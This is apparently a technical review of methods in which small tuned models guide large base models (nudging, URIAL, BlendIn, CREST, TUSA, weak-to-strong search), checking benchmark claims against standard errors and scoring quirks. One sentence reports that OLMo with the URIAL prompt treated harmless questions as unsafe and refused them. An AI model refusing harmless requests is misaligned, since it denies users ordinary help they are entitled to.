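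The URIAL row avoids most of these problems because it uses the same questions and scoring as nudging. On GSM8K with Gemma, URIAL recovers 94% of nudging's gain. The remaining 4.4 points are about twice the standard error, so nudging may have a small advantage there. With Llama-2, the two methods are level on GSM8K. On MMLU, URIAL leads by 6.5 points with Llama-2, about three times the standard error, and by a less certain 3.6 points with Gemma.

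One possible reason for nudging's weaker MMLU results is that a base model is often uncertain about the next word when it hasn't learned the relevant fact. Nudging then takes that word from a smaller model, which has probably learned fewer facts. With prompting, the large model generates every word.

The directly tuned models are also weaker baselines than they seem. Llama-2-70b-chat scores 8.3 points below its base model's few-shot result on GSM8K and 11.5 points below on MMLU. Nudging exactly matches the chat model on MMLU, so it falls short of the base model's few-shot result by the same amount. For Gemma, direct tuning and prompting the base model with five examples give practically the same MMLU score, 75.1% and 75.2%, which suggests that tuning added little of the knowledge that MMLU measures.

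In arithmetic, by contrast, tuning seems to have taught the small model a good deal of skill as well as an answer format. Google reports that the 2B Gemma base model scores 23.9% on GSM8K with five examples, while the tuned 2B model that did the nudging scores 63.8% with none. Some of the nudged system's 74.6% might therefore come from the small model's skill, even though the large model's ability is enough to explain the score.

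Fei and colleagues describe these tests as measures of zero-shot instruction following, and the bare prompt is fair for that purpose. A person who types a question into Gemma-2-27b does get lists of steps and invented options, and nudging fixes this. The 68-point gain measures how much more usable the model becomes when the prompt stays the same, not how much more arithmetic the combination can do.

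### Last-letter concatenation

The most striking result is on a test that asks the model to join the last letters of several words. Gemma-2-27b alone scores 6.7% and the small tuned model 4.7%, but the nudged combination scores 86.0%. The directly tuned 27B model scores 82.0%.

One question asks for the last letters of Louise, Mariano, Laura and Gerardo joined together, which gives "eoao". The base model listed nine letters, joined them into "eooanordo" and then made up more questions. The nudged version wrote each name beside its last letter and then joined the four letters, a layout that splits a difficult task into four easy ones. The small model probably prompted this layout, but the letters most likely came from the large model, because the small model almost always fails on its own and the large model's tuned version usually succeeds.

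URIAL raises Gemma-2-27b's score on this test to 62.0%, achieving 70% of nudging's gain without a second model, although none of the three examples that Zhao and colleagues print involves spelling. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 150 questions, in which case nudging's 24-point lead over URIAL is about five times its standard error. So nudging elicited the ability better than this prompt did. A prompt containing worked letter problems, the equivalent of few-shot GSM8K, would be a stronger comparison, but Fei and colleagues don't report one. The nudged system's 4-point lead over the directly tuned model could easily be due to chance.

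Llama-2-70b is harder to elicit. URIAL's three general examples raise its score only from 1.3% to 8.7%, while the words inserted by nudging raise it to 38.7%, above the 31.3% of Llama-2-70b-chat. With OLMo, every system scores zero, including the nudged and directly tuned ones, so nudging did not create an ability that both models lacked.

Formatting can also lower tuned models' scores on this test. Llama-3-70b-instruct scored 2.7% because it gave the letters in capitals, and ignoring case raised its score to 94%. If the small Gemma model made a similar mistake, its 4.7% would understate what it can do.

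The result therefore shows that two models can complement each other. One supplied a way of setting out the task and the other carried it out, and neither did both under the bare prompt. But the large model can solve most of the problems alone with a different prompt, so the result doesn't show that the combination can solve problems the large model can't.

### Two benchmarks, two rankings

Nudging clearly beats URIAL across all eleven standard tests. But on *just-eval-instruct*, a benchmark of open-ended requests scored by GPT-4o, URIAL is slightly ahead for two of the three model families.

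| Test and method | Llama-2 | Gemma-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven standard tests, URIAL | 47.6 | 59.8 | 16.2 |
| Eleven standard tests, nudging | 57.9 | 70.3 | 40.8 |
| *just-eval-instruct*, URIAL | 4.39 | 4.45 | 3.25 |
| *just-eval-instruct*, nudging | 4.24 | 4.41 | 3.28 |

(The separate results for Llama-2 with URIAL average 46.6%, so the published 47.6% is probably a misprint.)

Much of nudging's lead over URIAL on the standard tests comes from two of them, last-letter concatenation and Coin Flip. Without these, the lead shrinks from 11.3 points to 5.1 for Llama-2 and from 10.5 to 6.5 for Gemma-2. For OLMo, the lead is partly due to URIAL's prompt, which suits the model badly. With that prompt, OLMo treated harmless questions as unsafe and refused to answer them.

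Coin Flip is a strange test of ability because it doesn't use "flip" as most people would. In a typical question, a coin starts heads up, each person listed either flips it or doesn't, and the model has to answer whether it is still heads up. The expected answer assumes that each flip turns the coin over, but large tuned models tend to treat a flip as a random toss and answer that the chance is 50%. Gemma-2-27b-it scores 11.3% and the base model with URIAL 9.2%, both far below what random yes-or-no answers would score. The nudged version scores 42.7%.

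In one sample, the nudged Gemma model wrote that the coin would land either heads or tails up, then concluded that it was no longer heads up because someone had flipped it. The conclusion matched the stored answer, and Fei and colleagues had instructed GPT-4o to ignore the reasoning.

*just-eval-instruct*, which Lin and colleagues introduced, combines prompts from five existing datasets, including AlpacaEval. They cover creative writing, role-play, information and coding, with a separate set of safety prompts. For ordinary requests, GPT-4o gives each answer a score from 1 to 5 on five dimensions:

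- Helpfulness is how well the answer addresses the request.
- Clarity is how logically it is organised.
- Factuality is whether its information is accurate.
- Depth is how detailed and thorough it is.
- Engagement is how natural and human it sounds.

The benchmark's score is the average of the five scores. Only factuality is directly about truth, and GPT-4o has to judge it without a reference answer. Depth rewards detail, which usually takes more words, and engagement rewards tone. A system could therefore raise its average considerably without any added knowledge.

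URIAL's rules call for well-structured, comprehensive answers, and its examples open with a friendly greeting and continue in numbered points. The scores for clarity, depth and engagement reward much the same features, and none of the scores control for length. URIAL's lead might therefore reflect a closer match with the scoring rather than better answers.

Fei and colleagues don't give standard errors for these averages. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 and there were 800 answers, a difference between two systems would have a standard error of about 0.04. Then the 0.15-point difference for Llama-2 would be too large to put down to chance, but the differences for Gemma-2 and OLMo could be chance. Fei and colleagues also raised nudging's threshold for Gemma-2 and OLMo on this benchmark because they found it helped, so the small model intervened more often for those models.

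### Whether URIAL matches tuned models elsewhere

Lin and colleagues found that URIAL brought base models close to tuned ones on *just-eval-instruct*. Zhao and colleagues tested whether this held on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10.

| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
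| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL matched the tuned versions on first answers only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their original study. With 80 questions, its small leads there could easily be due to chance. For the other models in the table, the tuned version was at least a point better on first answers and much further ahead on follow-ups. URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions, which probably explains part of the wider gap on follow-ups. When Zhao and colleagues added a second exchange to each example, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned version's 7.73.

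Scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 are much lower. Llama-3.1-8B with URIAL has a length-controlled win rate of 7.3% against GPT-4 Turbo. Hayase and colleagues measured less than 1% for the same base model without URIAL, and 33.5% for a tuned 1B model. URIAL therefore provides only a small part of what the AlpacaEval judge rewards, at least for this model, though the two studies may have used different settings.

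Zhao and colleagues also found that decoding settings explain much of URIAL's success. The URIAL code uses greedy decoding with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. This can make a base model look much more capable by keeping it from getting stuck repeating itself. With those settings and no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on MT-Bench's first questions, against 7.00 with URIAL.

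Fei and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout and don't mention a repetition penalty for the base models, whose sample answers often loop. Nudging has its own rules against repetition, so some of its gain over the base model alone may come from breaking loops, which a decoding setting could do without a second model.

Another experiment separates the style of the examples from their content. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.52 with no examples, 6.99 with the full URIAL examples, and 6.94 when Zhao and colleagues kept only the answers. Pairing each question with an answer to a different question of the same type lowered the score to 6.24, and using answers to a different type of question lowered it to 4.13. The model evidently picks up the style of the answers, and an unsuitable style is worse than no examples.

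A prompt can also do better than URIAL. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates for a fourth example and kept the one with the best MT-Bench score. Adding it raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-answer score from 6.95 to 7.61. Choosing an example by its score on the test exaggerates the benefit, and on AlpacaEval Llama gained only 1.3 points, while Mistral's score fell slightly. Still, a carefully chosen prompt might narrow nudging's lead on some of the tests where URIAL lost.

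### The case for nudging

The strongest evidence for nudging comes from comparisons with its components. All systems receive the same bare instruction. Across eleven tests on three model families, the nudged system beats both the large base model and the small tuned model in 24 of 33 cases. Its average lead over the small model is 15.4 points for Llama-2, 14.6 for Gemma-2 and 9.5 for OLMo. The base model's poor format can't inflate this lead, because the small tuned model already answers in a suitable format. On GSM8K and MMLU, the leads for Llama-2 and Gemma-2 range from 9 to 21 points, at least four times the standard error, so the large base model contributes something.

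When the single-model options include the base model with the URIAL prompt, nudging beats all of them in 17 of the 33 cases. One is OLMo-7b on MultiArith, a test of arithmetic problems, where the nudged model scores 71.1%. The base model scores 35.0% with the bare prompt and 43.3% with URIAL, the small tuned model scores 34.4%, and the directly tuned 7B model scores 32.8%. Poor prompting of the base model is a less convincing explanation for this gain, although a few-shot prompt written for MultiArith might still narrow the difference.

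Fei and colleagues report that nudging Gemma recovers 93% of the large tuned model's performance with only 5% of the tokens coming from the small model. The 93% matches the share of the gap to the large tuned model that nudging closes on the eleven-test average, starting from the bare base model's 12.4%. The small model alone closes 70% of that gap. If the starting point is the base model with URIAL, nudging closes 72% of the gap, which is still a substantial improvement but depends partly on Coin Flip and last-letter concatenation.

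Nudging needs no handwritten examples, which take up space in the prompt and can fail badly on some models, as URIAL did on OLMo. With cached computation, nudging Llama-2-70b with a 7B model ran at 87% of the base model's normal speed. In smaller tests with 200 questions per benchmark, nudging scored 5 to 10 points higher on average than proxy-tuning.

Nudging also worked with models from different families, which would be useful to someone who has an older tuned model and a new base model. Gemma-2-27b nudged by Llama-2-7b-chat scored 65.3% on GSM8K and 67.0% on MMLU, beating Llama-2-70b-chat, which scored 48.5% and 57.4%. But Gemma-2-27b with URIAL scored higher than the mixed pair on both tests, at 70.2% and 70.4%, so much of the gain over Llama-2-70b-chat comes from Gemma being the stronger base model.

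The choice of small model can matter too. Within the Gemma family, larger nudging models improved results little, while a larger base model helped a lot. But when OLMo-7b-it nudged Gemma-2-27b, the GSM8K score was 43.3%, 22 points lower than with Llama-2-7b-chat. With Llama-3, the nudged 70B base model scored 68.5%, below the 73.3% of the 8B tuned model alone. Fei and colleagues attribute this to Llama-3's tuning having added mathematical and reasoning skills that its base models lack.

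## BlendIn: results across model pairs, tasks and sample sizes

Nudging works well with some small models and badly with others. Gan and colleagues measured how much its results vary between model pairs, then proposed BlendIn, which mixes the two models' probabilities where nudging would let the small model choose. They report improvements of up to 50% over nudging, but that figure comes from five prompts out of 100 and disappears on the full test set. One pair, Qwen guiding Llama, scores far lower on arithmetic than Qwen alone.

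### Gains and losses across nine pairs

The study covers nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Three small tuned models (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Gemma-3-1b-it and Qwen3-1.7B) each guided three base models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, making nine pairs. Gan and colleagues ran nudging with these pairs on six benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU, TruthfulQA, the multiple-choice science test ARC-Challenge, and two safety tests, XSTest and the safety prompts from *just-eval-instruct*.

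The choice of small model made a large difference. On GSM8K, nudging raised the score of the base model Llama-3.1-8B by 48 points when Gemma supplied the words but by only 16 when Qwen did. On TruthfulQA, all three small models lowered Llama's score, by 7 to 13 points. Qwen failed on every benchmark when it guided the base model from its own family, while Llama and Gemma guided base models from other families about as well as those from their own.

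Most of the 48-point gain could come from better elicitation, as in the original nudging experiments. Llama-3.1-8B alone scored 11% here, but it scored 55% when Hayase and colleagues gave it five worked examples.

### Intervention rate and vocabulary overlap

The intervention rate is the share of tokens at which the small model steps in. Pairs with a higher rate tended to score lower, and the correlation was significant on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and XSTest. Gan and colleagues call this the intervention paradox and put the danger level at roughly 20% of tokens. They explain it as a cascade. Where the base model is uncertain, the small model may be wrong too, as in their example where it supplies a plus sign instead of a minus. The base model then continues from the mistake, becomes uncertain again and triggers more interventions.

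Hard questions could also cause a high intervention rate, because they make the base model unsure, and they lead to wrong answers whatever the small model does. The nine pairs are built from the same few models, so they are not independent cases. In the main experiments, Qwen intervened on 22 to 34% of tokens and the other two small models on 9 to 28%, so the correlation may largely reflect something particular to Qwen.

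Gan and colleagues tested whether fewer interventions would help by rejecting all guidance once it passed 15% of tokens. GSM8K scores fell by 2 to 9 points for all four pairs they tried, and they concluded that the quality of the suggestions matters more than the number. Llama guiding Gemma had one of the biggest losses, even though the pair's average rate was already below 15%. If the cap applied to a running count, it may have cut off guidance in the first few words of an answer, where a single insertion is a large share of the text and nudging has much of its effect.

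Gan and colleagues also tested whether pairs fail because the base model gives the small model's words low probability. They generated 100 tokens under guidance and counted how often the small model's suggestion was among the base model's 50 most probable tokens. Across the six benchmarks, the correlation between this overlap and performance ranged from −0.25 to +0.05, and none was significant, so they reject the explanation. With only nine pairs, though, a correlation has to exceed 0.67 in size to be significant. The GSM8K result of −0.07 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.70 to +0.62, so the test could have missed a strong relationship. Overlap alone is still a poor way to choose a pair, because there were clear exceptions, such as Qwen guiding Llama, which had high overlap and poor results.

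### How BlendIn mixes the probabilities

BlendIn steps in when the base model's top token has a probability below 0.4. Instead of taking the small model's word, it computes a weighted average of the two models' probabilities for each token and picks the token with the highest result:

P(w) = α · P_guidance(w) + (1 − α) · P_base(w).

The weight α depends on how confident each model is. If g and b are the probabilities that the guidance model and the base model give to their own top tokens, then

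α = g/(g + b) + 0.1 · P_base(the guidance model's top token),

with a maximum of 1. The second term gives the guidance model slightly more weight when the base model also finds its choice plausible.

Suppose the base model gives "plus" 35% and "minus" 10%. If the guidance model gives "minus" 90% and "plus" 5%, α is 0.73 and "minus" wins by 68% to 13%. If the guidance model prefers "minus" only slightly, by 40% to 35%, α falls to 0.54 and "plus" wins by 35% to 26%. Nudging would have followed the guidance model in both cases.

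In this weighting, α measures confidence rather than correctness, although Gan and colleagues describe the weighting as quality-aware. A small model that is confident in a wrong answer gets more weight than one that is less confident in the right answer. For models from different families, BlendIn blends only the tokens that both vocabularies contain.

### The combination against its components

The main experiments used 100 questions from each benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent for pairs from different families. On GSM8K, the guidance models alone appear to score 53% for Qwen and 45% for Gemma.

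| Test | Guidance → base | Base alone | Guidance alone | Nudging | BlendIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen → Llama | 11 | 53 | 27 | 31 |
| GSM8K | Qwen → Gemma | 32 | 53 | 54 | 56 |
| GSM8K | Gemma → Llama | 11 | 45 | 59 | 60 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen → Llama | 58 | 48 | 48 | 50 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen → Gemma | 40 | 48 | 40 | 42 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemma → Llama | 58 | 46 | 45 | 50 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama → Gemma | 40 | 50 | 47 | 49 |

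On GSM8K, Qwen guiding Llama scores 22 points below the 1.7B Qwen model alone, a gap of about three times the standard error. Qwen guiding Gemma scores 3 points above Qwen alone, which is well within the noise. Gemma guiding Llama beats both models alone by at least 15 points, but nudging had already achieved nearly all of that lead. The pair's 60% is also not far above the 55% that Llama scored with worked examples.

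On TruthfulQA, no combination beats the better of its two models. Gemma scores 6 points below its guidance model when guided by Qwen and 1 point below when guided by Llama, though either difference could be chance. The two combinations built on Llama score slightly above their guidance models but 8 points below Llama alone. These two results don't fit Gan and colleagues' claim that BlendIn improves on the untuned base model even when that model beats its guidance model.

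A percentage improvement over nudging doesn't show any of this, because it compares two combinations with each other and not with their component models. For Qwen guiding Llama on GSM8K, the results report the rise from 27% to 31% as a 15% improvement. BlendIn would have needed a 96% improvement over nudging to match Qwen alone.

Qwen did at least as well as Gemma on GSM8K when each worked alone, but Llama reached 60% with Gemma as its guide and only 31% with Qwen. A small model's own accuracy evidently doesn't predict how well it will guide another model, and some of the trouble must come from how the two models interact rather than from Qwen alone.

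### The improvement of up to 50%

The largest published percentage gains come from low starting scores. The table lists each gain with the number of prompts used to measure it and, where Gan and colleagues also ran the full test set, the result on that set.

| Published gain | Guidance → base | Test | Score on 100 prompts | Extra prompts passed | Full test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Llama → Gemma | XSTest | 10 → 15 | 5 | 90 → 90 |
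| 40% | Gemma → Gemma | XSTest | 10 → 14 | 4 | not run |
| 33% | Qwen → Llama | XSTest | 3 → 4 | 1 | 52 → 54 |
| 15% | Qwen → Llama | GSM8K | 27 → 31 | 4 | 29 → 29 |
| 11% | Gemma → Llama | TruthfulQA | 45 → 50 | 5 | not run |

Passing one more prompt is a 33% improvement when nudging passes three prompts and a 2% improvement when it passes 59. None of the gains could be statistically significant on its own. Even if BlendIn corrected five answers and spoiled none, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

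Taken together, the results are a little more favourable to BlendIn. The main experiments contain 18 comparisons between BlendIn and nudging (six model pairs on three benchmarks). BlendIn scored higher in ten and tied in the other eight. In total, it passed 28 more prompts out of 1,800, or 1.6 percentage points. This is some evidence of a small real gain, but the comparisons are not independent because they share questions and models.

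The 40% gain is uncertain even on the sample, because an appendix lists the same pair's BlendIn score on XSTest as 10%, not 14%. A score of 10% would mean no improvement over nudging.

In their July 2026 abstract, Gan and colleagues report consistent gains of up to 50% "on challenging model pairs". But the 50% gain comes from Llama guiding Gemma, which they use elsewhere in the study as their example of a pair that performs well and needs little intervention.

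### Full test sets and conflicting figures

Gan and colleagues tested three model pairs on the full versions of three benchmarks. The published score stayed the same in six of the nine comparisons and rose by 1 or 2 points in the other three. The largest rise, from 52% to 54%, was on XSTest, where each score has a margin of error of about 6 points.

The BlendIn paper describes the full-set gains as modest and acknowledges that they "do not consistently reach statistical significance". It still interprets the pattern as support for BlendIn, because the method helps pairs with a high intervention rate and does not harm the others. It predicts better results from larger guidance models and from tuning α for each task.

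The claimed pattern depends on which rates count as "high". The study first puts the threshold at about 20%, but on the full test sets it treats only rates above 31% as high. Qwen's two pairs had rates of 22% and 24% on GSM8K and gained nothing. On TruthfulQA, Qwen guiding Gemma gained nothing at 30.9%, while Qwen guiding Llama gained one point at 31.5%. With so few comparisons, a cutoff that falls between the ties and the gains is weak support for the pattern.

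XSTest scores differ greatly between the two sets of results. Llama guiding Gemma gets 15% on 100 prompts and 90% on the full set, and Gan and colleagues don't explain why. The published margins imply that the full run had about 250 of XSTest's 450 prompts. Even if the pair had failed all the other 200, random samples of 100 from all 450 would have averaged 50%, so chance can't account for the gap.

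The 100-prompt results are also hard to reconcile. The small Llama and Gemma models score 94% and 96% on XSTest alone, while the directly tuned large models score only 15% and 14%. If these scores are comparable, every combination is about 80 points worse than its guidance model, and so is the tuned model that the study treats as an upper bound. A difference in scoring seems more likely. Until someone explains the gap, the XSTest percentages, including the 50%, are hard to interpret.

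The value of the adaptive weight is also uncertain, because its reported scores conflict. In a test of BlendIn's settings, described as covering the full test sets, Qwen guiding Llama scored 12% on GSM8K and 30% on TruthfulQA with the default adaptive weight. The full-set results for the same pair and settings are 29% and 47%. Fixed weights reached as much as 28% and 47%. If the higher default scores are right, the adaptive weight does as well as the best fixed one without tuning, but if the lower ones are right, a constant α of 0.5 would have been much better.

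### The follow-up methods of August and September 2026

In August, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) turned to models specialised in code, mathematics or medicine, whose extra training can weaken their safety. Their new method, CREST, described in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, changes the base model's internal activations instead of its token probabilities. It lets the model write up to 15 tokens and checks whether the activations resemble those of unsafe answers. If they do, CREST uses the guidance model to derive a correction and adds it to those activations for the next 50 tokens.

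The August study also tested BlendIn on Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model that scores 79.0% on GSM8K without guidance. Three of the guidance models lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points. With Qwen3-8B it fell to 27.7%, mostly because the combination kept writing after reaching the right answer and the scorer took a later number. The correct number appeared somewhere other than the end in 61.3% of the Qwen-guided outputs and in 11.5% of Mathstral's own. If those outputs counted as correct, the scores would be 89.0% with Qwen guidance and 90.5% without. The gap would shrink from 51 points to 1.5, so in this case the scoring method made the combination look worse.

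A similar problem may have lowered the score of Qwen guiding Llama in the first study. Gan and colleagues argue that the problem is rare between general-purpose models, but Qwen is the weak guide in both studies. Counting buried answers for the earlier pair would show whether the problem lowered its score.

On safety, BlendIn scored the same as the unassisted base model in all three fields.

| Safety test | Base alone | Nudging | BlendIn | CREST |
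|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, % (lower is better) | 18 | 17 | 18 | 14 |
| XSTest, mathematics model, % | 92 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
| Refusal of unsafe medical requests, % | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 |

CREST's headline improvement of "up to 22.2%" is the relative fall in insecure code from 18% to 14%. With 351 prompts, that is about 14 fewer insecure programs. This is stronger evidence than a difference of five prompts in 100, but chance could still produce a gap this large if the scores came from separate samples.

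The August study uses larger samples than the first and includes knowledge-based tasks: GSM8K, the medical exam MedQA and the programming test HumanEval. These tasks check whether steering harms performance, and CREST's scores with and without it differ by at most a point. The main results include the base model alone but not the guidance model alone. This omission matters more for safety, where a well-tuned general model might match the combination by itself, than for the knowledge-based tasks, where CREST claims no gain. A fair comparison would test each system on both safety and the specialised work.

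In September, *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced TUSA, which also tries to limit bad guidance. Its guide is a tiny network of 4 million parameters that accepts or rejects the tokens a base model proposes. The paper found that this network often only slightly favored one choice over the other. TUSA therefore uses the network only when the network's confidence, multiplied by a measure of the proposed word's rarity, exceeds a recent average. This skips about half of the interventions.

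Zhu and colleagues compare BlendIn with the base model, the only component that can run alone, since the guide can't write answers. But the benchmarks they name cover safety and open-ended requests, and none is knowledge-based. Reward models supply the scores, and the reported gain is the share of wins minus the share of losses, so a 12% gain means a 56% win rate with ties counted as half. The AlpacaEval results are all multiples of half a point, which fits a sample of about 200 prompts, not the full 805. With 200 prompts, the standard error can reach 7 points, which is more than the average AlpacaEval gain of 4.9.

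TUSA's largest reported gain in "safety preference" over the method that uses the guide at every token is 15.6%, for Mistral-7B-v0.1 on the safety set PKU-SafeRLHF. The safety preference score combines helpfulness, which rose by 36.2 points, with harmlessness, which fell by 5.5 points.

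## Weak-to-strong search: a gain reported with length control

Weak-to-strong search uses small models to choose among continuations that a large model has written. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 34.4% to 37.9% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and from 16.0% to 20.1% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. These gains are better evidence than a raw win rate over a base model, because both large models could already follow instructions. But using the same small models only to pick the best of several complete answers gives about half of the average gain. GPT-4 models also rated the small models' training data and judged the results.

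### How the search chooses text

The large model writes in chunks of a fixed length, and two small models score what it has written. One small model has gone through preference tuning, and the other is the same model before that stage. A partial answer y′ to a prompt x gets the score

log π_tuned(y′|x) − log π_untuned(y′|x),

which is the implicit reward from emulated fine-tuning. Here it ranks finished chunks and leaves the large model's token probabilities alone.

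The search keeps W partial answers at a time. For each one, the large model samples K continuations of L tokens, and the search keeps the W highest-scoring of the W × K candidates. This repeats until all W answers are complete, and the search returns the one with the highest score. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zhou and colleagues used W = 4, K = 4 and L = 30, so each round kept the best 4 of 16 candidates.

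The score depends only on the ratio of the two small models' probabilities. Suppose the tuned model gives one continuation a probability of 0.0002 and the untuned model gives it 0.0001, while both give another continuation 0.003. The first scores log 2, or 0.69, and the second scores 0. The search keeps the first, although both small models assign the second a much higher probability.

Best-of-N is the special case in which a chunk is long enough to hold a whole answer, K equals N and W equals 1. Shorter chunks let the search drop a bad answer early and use the samples to continue better ones. Dropping answers early makes sense only if an unfinished answer's score predicts its final score. Zhou and colleagues prove that it does for an ideally tuned model, which real small models only approximate. In the ideal case, the running score equals the expected value of continuing from that point,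 up to scaling and a constant for each prompt.

The method needs only text from the large model, so it works with models that have different vocabularies and with models available only through an API, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

A weak model can improve a strong one because recognising a good answer can be easier than writing one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model to distinguish valid routes, which visit every point of a network once and return to the start, from invalid ones. The model's log-ratio score was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, but the model could not generate a single valid route.

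### Results on AlpacaEval 2.0

Zhou and colleagues used two public 7B models, zephyr-7b-beta and tulu-2-dpo-7b, as guides. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge. Best-of-N used the same guides and number of samples as the search.

| Large model | Samples | Alone | Zephyr, best-of-N | Zephyr, search | Tulu, best-of-N | Tulu, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
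| Llama-2-7b-chat | 16 | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 4 | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 16 | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 4 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 4 | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

Alone, Zephyr scores 13.2% and Tulu 9.5%. In nine of the ten pairings, the combination beats the better of its two models by 2.9 to 4.7 points. The exception is Llama-2-7b-chat with Zephyr, where the guide is the stronger model and the combination beats it by less than half a point. Many results in the earlier sections did not show a gain over the better model.

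The search generates 4 or 16 times as many tokens as an ordinary answer, so part of its gain could come from the extra sampling. Zhou and colleagues tested this with plain beam search, in which the large model keeps its own 4 or 16 most probable partial answers without a guide. This changed the four Llama models' scores by between −1.0 and +0.5 points, so extra computation was not enough by itself. But the most probable answers aren't necessarily good ones, and a stronger baseline would have the large model judge its own samples and pick the best.

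The search can matter more in other methods. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) mixes two models' probabilities to make a model refuse harmful requests, and it also uses an LLM judge to choose between beams. For Llama-3.1-8B, about half of the safety gain remained when an untuned model replaced the tuned guide.

Best-of-N raises the win rate by an average of 1.8 points over the ten pairings, and the search adds another 1.7. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with Zephyr, best-of-4 raises it by 3.6 points and the search by 4.1. The search's lead on this model is only 0.5 points with Zephyr and 1.2 with Tulu, although Zhou and colleagues write that it significantly outperforms best-of-N.

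Emulated fine-tuning ran only on the two Llama-2 models, which share the guides' vocabulary. Even with the best of four settings, it changed their scores by between −1.0 and +0.4 points. It generates only one answer, so it uses less sampling than the search. That difference favours the search, so best-of-N is the better baseline.

### The gain against its sampling error

Zhou and colleagues give no standard errors for AlpacaEval, but the formula from the first section gives a rough estimate. With 805 prompts, Llama-3-70B-Instruct's two scores each have a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the scores came from separate samples, the 3.5-point gain would have a standard error of 2.4 points and would not be statistically significant. The 4.1-point gain for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would have a standard error of 1.9 points and would just pass the usual threshold for significance.

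In a paired comparison, the gain for Llama-3-70B-Instruct would be statistically significant if the verdicts on its guided and unguided answers had a correlation of at least about 0.45.

The consistency of the results is stronger evidence. All five models improved with both guides, and the average gain with the Zephyr guide was 3.7 points. That average would have a standard error of about 0.9 if the five comparisons were independent. They share prompts, so the standard error is only approximate, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

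The lead over best-of-N is less certain. It averages 1.1 points with Zephyr, which could easily be due to chance, and 2.3 with Tulu, which probably isn't. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) reports a smaller AlpacaEval experiment in which noise also made it hard to distinguish best-of-N from another way of choosing among samples.

### What the raw win rates suggest about length

Zhou and colleagues don't report answer lengths, but their appendix includes raw win rates. With Zephyr, Llama-3-70B-Instruct's raw win rate rose from 32.2% to 38.4%, a gain of 6.3 points, compared with 3.5 after length control. With Tulu, the raw gain was 7.6 points and the length-controlled gain was 4.7. Length control removed about two-fifths of the gain in both cases, which suggests that the search chose longer answers.

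The scoring rule, which sums over tokens without dividing by length, could produce this effect. A finished answer's score stops changing, while the scores of unfinished answers can keep rising. If the guide's tuning made it favour longer answers, the search would tend to drop candidates that stop early.

For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, length control has the opposite effect. Its raw win rate rose by only 2.0 points with Zephyr, from 10.6% to 12.6%, and length control doubles that gain, probably because the model's answers were much shorter than the reference's. Llama-3-70B-Instruct's raw win rate rose about three times as much, even though its length-controlled gain is smaller.

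Preference tuning raised the Tulu guide's raw win rate from 5.4% to 8.1%, but its length-controlled win rate only from 9.0% to 9.5%. This fits the finding of Hu and colleagues that such tuning made Tulu 2's answers about 40% longer. Yet when the search used the difference between the tuned and untuned models to choose text, Llama-3-70B-Instruct gained 4.7 points after length control. The guide may steer the search toward better content that it can't write itself, or toward some other feature that the judge scores highly.

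Razin and colleagues' results make the second explanation plausible. They compared log-ratio scores with reward models that have a separate output for the score. With the same preference data used for training, the log-ratio scores relied more on the particular tokens in an answer and did worse when the answer was paraphrased or translated, though they did as well or better on mathematics and code. A scorer that responds to particular wording could easily select for tone or formatting, and length control wouldn't remove that effect.

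### Preference leakage

Zhou and colleagues don't describe the guides' preference data, but the developers of both guides used UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 rated. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, is a later model from the same family. The search may therefore choose answers that GPT-4 models in particular rate highly.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the general problem, in which a judge favours a model because its training data came from a model related to the judge. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then tuned separate copies of two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the tuned models against each other.

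On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o preferred its own Mistral student to Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons, while Gemini preferred the GPT-4o student in only 36.8%. The answers were the same, so the gap of 18 points comes from the judges. To calculate the leakage score, Li and colleagues take each student's win rate under its own judge, subtract the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, and divide by that average. They then average the results for the two students:

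(9.15/45.95 + 9.15/54.05)/2 = 18.4%.

For an evenly matched pair, each judge's shift from the average in percentage points is therefore about half the leakage score.

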